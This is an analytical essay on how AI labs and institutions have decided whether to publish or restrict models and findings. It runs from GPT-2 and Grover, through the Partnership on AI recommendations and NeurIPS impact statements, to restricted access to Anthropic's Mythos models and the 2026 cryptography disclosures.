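Rowan Zellers, at the University of Washington, made the most developed case that withholding such models is itself dangerous. In May 2019 Zellers and colleagues announced Grover, a model they built to write fake news. A user could supply a headline and a web address, and Grover would write a matching article. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda.

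Zellers argued that attackers would build such generators anyway, so defenders needed to study them first. He had evidence that a generator could also serve as a defence, since the largest version of Grover could be adapted to recognise Grover's articles with 92% accuracy. He told Shevlane, "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it". His group had built its own model partly because OpenAI offered it only limited access to GPT-2, which Zellers thought too little for serious research.

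Zellers's group, however, at first published only its training code and smaller generators. It sent the largest generator to researchers who asked by email, after searching the web for their names. It made that model public in September, after others had released similar ones.

OpenAI's later results weakened the argument that defenders need the generator. Its best detector was adapted from RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and it outperformed detectors of the same size adapted from GPT-2. OpenAI still needed samples of GPT-2's writing to train the detector, but a lab can publish samples without publishing the model, as OpenAI did in May. Samples would not be enough for a researcher who wants to know what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model or changing how it picks words.

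### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Zellers's argument resembles one from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps people fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, examined whether that argument carries over to AI. They asked whether publishing a piece of research would help attackers more than defenders. They left out the other benefits of openness, such as faster science, so finding that publication helps attackers more would not by itself justify secrecy.

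The analysis starts with "counterfactual possession", the knowledge people would have obtained without the publication. If attackers could have discovered a method themselves or learned it from one another, publishing it gives them little. The same holds for defenders. The next factor is the capacity to apply the knowledge. Attackers have to notice the research, understand it and have whatever else they need to use it. Publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Who these people are depends on what a lab releases. Trained weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train a model, while code is most useful to less skilled programmers.

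For knowledge to help defenders, someone has to work on a solution, an effective solution has to be possible, and people have to adopt it at a reasonable cost. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. This flaw did not meet the conditions, because the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

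Shevlane and Dafoe think that many misuses of AI are more like a flaw in a lock than a flaw in software, because they exploit social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch and few people would want to give up. Software might detect the fake, but someone would have to monitor private calls and put up with false alarms. Detection can also help the attacker. When Grover's creators discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. The defenders are also often large companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could discover much of the published knowledge themselves.

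Whittlestone and Ovadya tentatively conclude that publication would do more to increase misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of AI cases. They base this on a comparison of examples and do not measure how common such cases are. For GPT-2, the framework suggests that the full model's weights would have helped spammers and small propaganda groups most. Governments could train their own models, and the least skilled attackers could do little with any version. Solaiman and colleagues likewise expected the delay to affect mainly attackers with low or middling resources.

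A common objection to withholding is that someone else will publish the same thing soon. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should leave this out of the decision and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every lab reasons that the others will publish anyway, all of them will publish, even if each would have preferred that nobody did.

This is a good reason to want a shared norm, and it is close to the argument that persuaded Leahy. It is less convincing as advice to a lab acting alone. If rivals will publish next month whatever the lab does, withholding a model gains a month and deprives other researchers of the model. The belief about efficacy covers two predictions, one about what a single lab can achieve and one about what a field could achieve together. GPT-2 provides evidence mainly about the first, since only some groups cooperated. A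 delay of several months was possible for a model that students could copy. Its usefulness depends on what defenders did with the time, and the main result was detection research that platforms had not yet put into use.

### Why researchers accepted or resisted the delay

For his dissertation, Shevlane conducted 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021 about GPT-2 and two later changes in how researchers shared their work. His sample was not random. Most of the researchers he emailed never replied, and those who did were probably unusually interested in risk or publication. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people gave than of how common each reason was.

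Many researchers thought that judging a model's risks was their job, and they resented having to wait for access along with the general public. OpenAI staff replied that an AI researcher might help detect machine-written text but would know little about how propagandists could use it to topple a government. The delay also caused friction over credit, because OpenAI had to justify it by saying that GPT-2 could do something new, and researchers who saw the model as a small advance thought the lab was boasting. Some also feared that the field would eventually lose its funding if the public became alarmed.

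Others rejected the idea that researchers should control the effects of their work at all. A senior researcher at a large company could not imagine a model that would do more harm than good, because they believed knowledge is beneficial on the whole. Shevlane objects that a trained model is also a tool, which people can use without learning anything from it. Several interviewees thought preventing misuse was up to governments. One doctoral student expected their own research to be "pretty harmful" but carried on because they believed someone else would do it otherwise.

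Companies were more willing to go along with the delay. Hugging Face, which favours open-source AI, held back its larger copy of GPT-2 partly because it had borrowed so much from OpenAI and thought it unfair to publish first. Nvidia published the code for a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 but withheld the weights, a decision an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. Companies also have lawyers, press officers and internal reviewers who can stop a release, whereas universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing.

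Whittlestone and Ovadya had suggested that people's views on release mostly follow from their beliefs about risk, efficacy and future needs, but developers' decisions about their own models were less closely tied to those beliefs. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought that OpenAI exaggerated the danger of fake news and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology, but it withheld its own model out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question. Zellers was not worried about Grover either, but he initially withheld the largest version from the public because releasing it might "rub people the wrong way".

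## Publication rules and restricted access, 2020 to 2026

In OpenAI's November 2019 report on GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues cited the July 2019 paper on how to share models. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations, which followed two years of meetings with researchers. It cites the October 2019 paper when discussing the disagreement over how to balance open inquiry against preventing harm, and the July paper when discussing redaction, staged release and vetted access.

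The citations show that people who wrote about release policy had read the papers. They are weaker evidence that the papers changed anyone's policy, because everyone involved was drawing on the same discussions. The October paper had used the Partnership's work. The July paper had endorsed a 2018 proposal by the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues to consider negative effects in peer review, and the Partnership directly credits that proposal for its own recommendation on the subject.

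### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

1. Researchers should report how large an advance they have made and why, what its consequences might be, and how much computing it took. The computing figure helps others estimate what an attacker would need to train a similar model.
2. Researchers should discuss consequences routinely, for example in seminars and with colleagues in other disciplines.
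3. Research leaders should review possible consequences early, while a team can still change its plans.
4. Research leaders should commend people who point out harmful consequences. Researchers may otherwise keep quiet for fear of losing funding, or of a rival publishing first while their own paper sits in review.
5. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers check whether authors have dealt adequately with the consequences of their work.
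6. Conferences and journals should set up a separate process for papers whose risks might justify withholding them.

Under this scheme ordinary reviewers don't have to decide whether a paper is too dangerous to publish. The Partnership describes what can happen when a publisher has no clear procedure. In June 2020, after a university announced that Springer would publish a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces, a large group of researchers wrote to Springer to oppose it. Springer replied that it had only been considering the paper for a conference and had rejected it.

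The Partnership also suggests matching the amount of discussion to the size of the advance, so that a small improvement needs only a short statement citing earlier work. The slow drip problem from the July paper applies here. The Partnership concedes in a footnote that a minor advance could push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and leaves such cases to the separate review.

The recommendations give particular jobs to researchers, their managers and publishers, which partly answers the October paper's questions about who should decide and how. The recommendations set no threshold for withholding a paper. The Partnership also left two of the harder tasks, creating advisory bodies and sorting AI research by level of risk, for later work.

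### Impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, the conference for which Whittlestone and Ovadya had written their October paper, required authors to include a broader impact statement on the possible benefits and harms of their work for its 2020 meeting. The statement did not count towards the page limit. In 2021 the conference introduced a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. The Partnership welcomed the checklist for giving authors and reviewers more structure, but noted that few conferences yet required such reporting.

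Impact statements easily become generic. Every paper on face recognition could repeat the same worry about surveillance, so the Partnership on AI advises authors to concentrate on what their own advance makes possible. A specific statement helps reviewers more, but it might also help someone looking for ideas for misuse. On its page about publication norms, the Partnership asks whether authors could submit their discussion of risks privately alongside the paper. Private submission would avoid the attention hazard, but other researchers who might have suggested a defence would not see the discussion.

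An impact statement requires authors to write about harm but does not restrict what they release. Conferences also have little influence over a lab that announces a model in a blog post, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

### From published weights to hosted models

The companies that train the largest models have made the more consequential decisions. In 2020 OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, private and offered the model as a hosted service, so customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's output. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, add safeguards and close accounts, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights. Hosting therefore makes the access ratchet easier to resist. It also lets the company charge for each use.

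Anthropic restricted access much more tightly in early April 2026, when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Only approved organisations could use it. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* reports that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and says the restriction was meant to give defenders a head start. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

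On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic gave no date for a general release. It was waiting for safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough to allow legitimate security work. As far as it knew, no developer had built any that met both requirements. Waiting for safeguards was one of the timing options in the July paper.

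The US government used export controls to suspend all access to the next version, Mythos 5, and to Fable 5, a related model with safeguards. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

By November Anthropic was offering a single model under two names. The public could use Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 was for security teams and life scientists who had passed the company's vetting. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. The safeguards hindered honest users very little on that test, but the comparison doesn't measure how well they stop attackers.

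OpenAI adopted a similar policy for its Astra model. On 1 September it announced that it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

### Concentrated power and commercial motives

People who fear that caution will concentrate power can point to Anthropic's partners. Several of the world's largest technology companies got the model first, while most small firms had to wait. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 organisations. Many of the partners maintain code that large numbers of other organisations rely on, so their repairs protect people who never use the model. That is a good reason to start with them, but their repairs do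 little for a hospital that runs its own old software.

Critics also suspect that companies present commercial secrecy as caution. The Partnership on AI had warned that a business might adopt an overly restrictive release policy to protect its intellectual property while claiming to act responsibly. In September 2026, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic, which were planning stock market listings, as trying to reassure governments about risk while persuading investors that they were growing fast.

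There is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic restricts access to protect itself from competitors. It released a version of the model to the public once safeguards were in place, and it now charges vetted users of Mythos about a third of the preview's price. But a company worried about misuse and a company worried about competitors would both keep their weights private, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the policy. Whittlestone and Ovadya had hoped that an established process would make labs justify their secrecy, but Anthropic does its own vetting.

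### How long a head start lasts

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its "critical" cybersecurity threshold about five months after Mythos Preview appeared.

A shorter estimate comes from an unnamed source, who told Reuters in December that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, this figure helps estimate how soon anyone could download a model as capable as the restricted ones. But it is second-hand, and it compares countries instead of measuring the lag of open-weight models. Defenders would have longer if a Chinese lab matched an American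 model but didn't release the weights, and no time if someone stole the American model's weights.

Defenders also need time after they find the flaws. Within two months, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company reported that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching them. These defenders were still better placed than the people trying to prepare for GPT-2, because they could patch what they found.

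### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Labs also had to decide what to do with discoveries their models helped make. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described improved attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. The attacks did not affect any system in use. On 30 November, the company published results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

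It kept other findings secret. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government offices announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

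The October paper's five questions apply to this case too. Of the available release options, the two companies chose a very limited one. They disclosed that the weaknesses existed, lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, the official replacements for vulnerable encryption. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They told the US government first. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, dates the private conversations to the summer.

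Even this limited disclosure was risky, because attackers learned from it that there was something to find. But organisations have to replace their own encryption, and they needed a reason to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Neither company gave a general rule for when to withhold a finding, but Anthropic published results that threatened no working system and held back those that affected encryption in use. That test is workable in cryptography, where researchers can often tell which systems depend on an algorithm, but it would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose model.

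The process was mostly private. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. VandeHei likens the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the NSA has also proposed rules for future work. Researchers in AI companies would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

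Few outsiders took part. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) writes that academic cryptographers have largely stayed silent and that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

In practice the NSA has managed much of the response. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. It is also the country's main codebreaking agency, so if it saw every finding first, it would learn of flaws it could exploit before most defenders did. An independent board would not have that conflict of interest.

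### The pause in research

The NSA also asked the companies to pause AI-powered cryptography research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so, according to Reuters' sources, who said Anthropic paused in October and Google in November. VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied. The joint statement did not mention a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has supported the government's role, calling codebreaking research a "huge national security issue".

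The day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued against slowing such research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, especially when people need time to fix them, but she distinguishes this from slowing discovery. Cryptographers trust a system because others have tried hard to break it and failed, and she doubts that anyone can keep mathematical results within one country or a few labs. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement, although according to Reuters both had paused the work she was defending.

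Her argument is especially strong for the replacements. The government wants organisations to move quickly to post-quantum encryption, some of which relies on lattice mathematics, and researchers need to keep attacking it to find out whether it is secure. If the pause covers those tests, organisations will be switching to new systems while researchers can't use some of the best tools for checking them.

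The case for a pause is that the labs' work could leak. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China might steal it, and a pause would keep labs from producing new results that could be stolen. A short pause while a lab improves its security therefore makes sense, but a long one is harder to defend if competitors abroad keep working. According to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic's pause had already set it back nearly two months, which is about two-thirds of American labs' lead if they really are only 90 days ahead.

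Soghoian expects the NSA's effort to fail for this reason, telling Reuters that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Shevlane and Dafoe had advised researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow, but an American agency can impose a policy on only part of the field. This is the defector problem from the July paper, and the likely defectors are foreign labs.

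### What outsiders could check

Because the findings were secret, the public also could not judge the official reassurances. With no algorithm named, security specialists used hints in the government's guidance to try to work out what had gone wrong. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will take down important systems by rushing to replace their encryption. Ovadya and Whittlestone had warned that withholding findings could cause this kind of panic.

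The companies still had good reason not to name the algorithms, since that would have shown attackers where to start. Soghoian proposes briefing cryptographers and letting them talk, and having NIST, the civilian standards agency, speak for the government instead of the NSA doing so. Independent experts could then confirm how serious the problem is without publishing a method of attack, though they would have to agree with the government on how much they could reveal.
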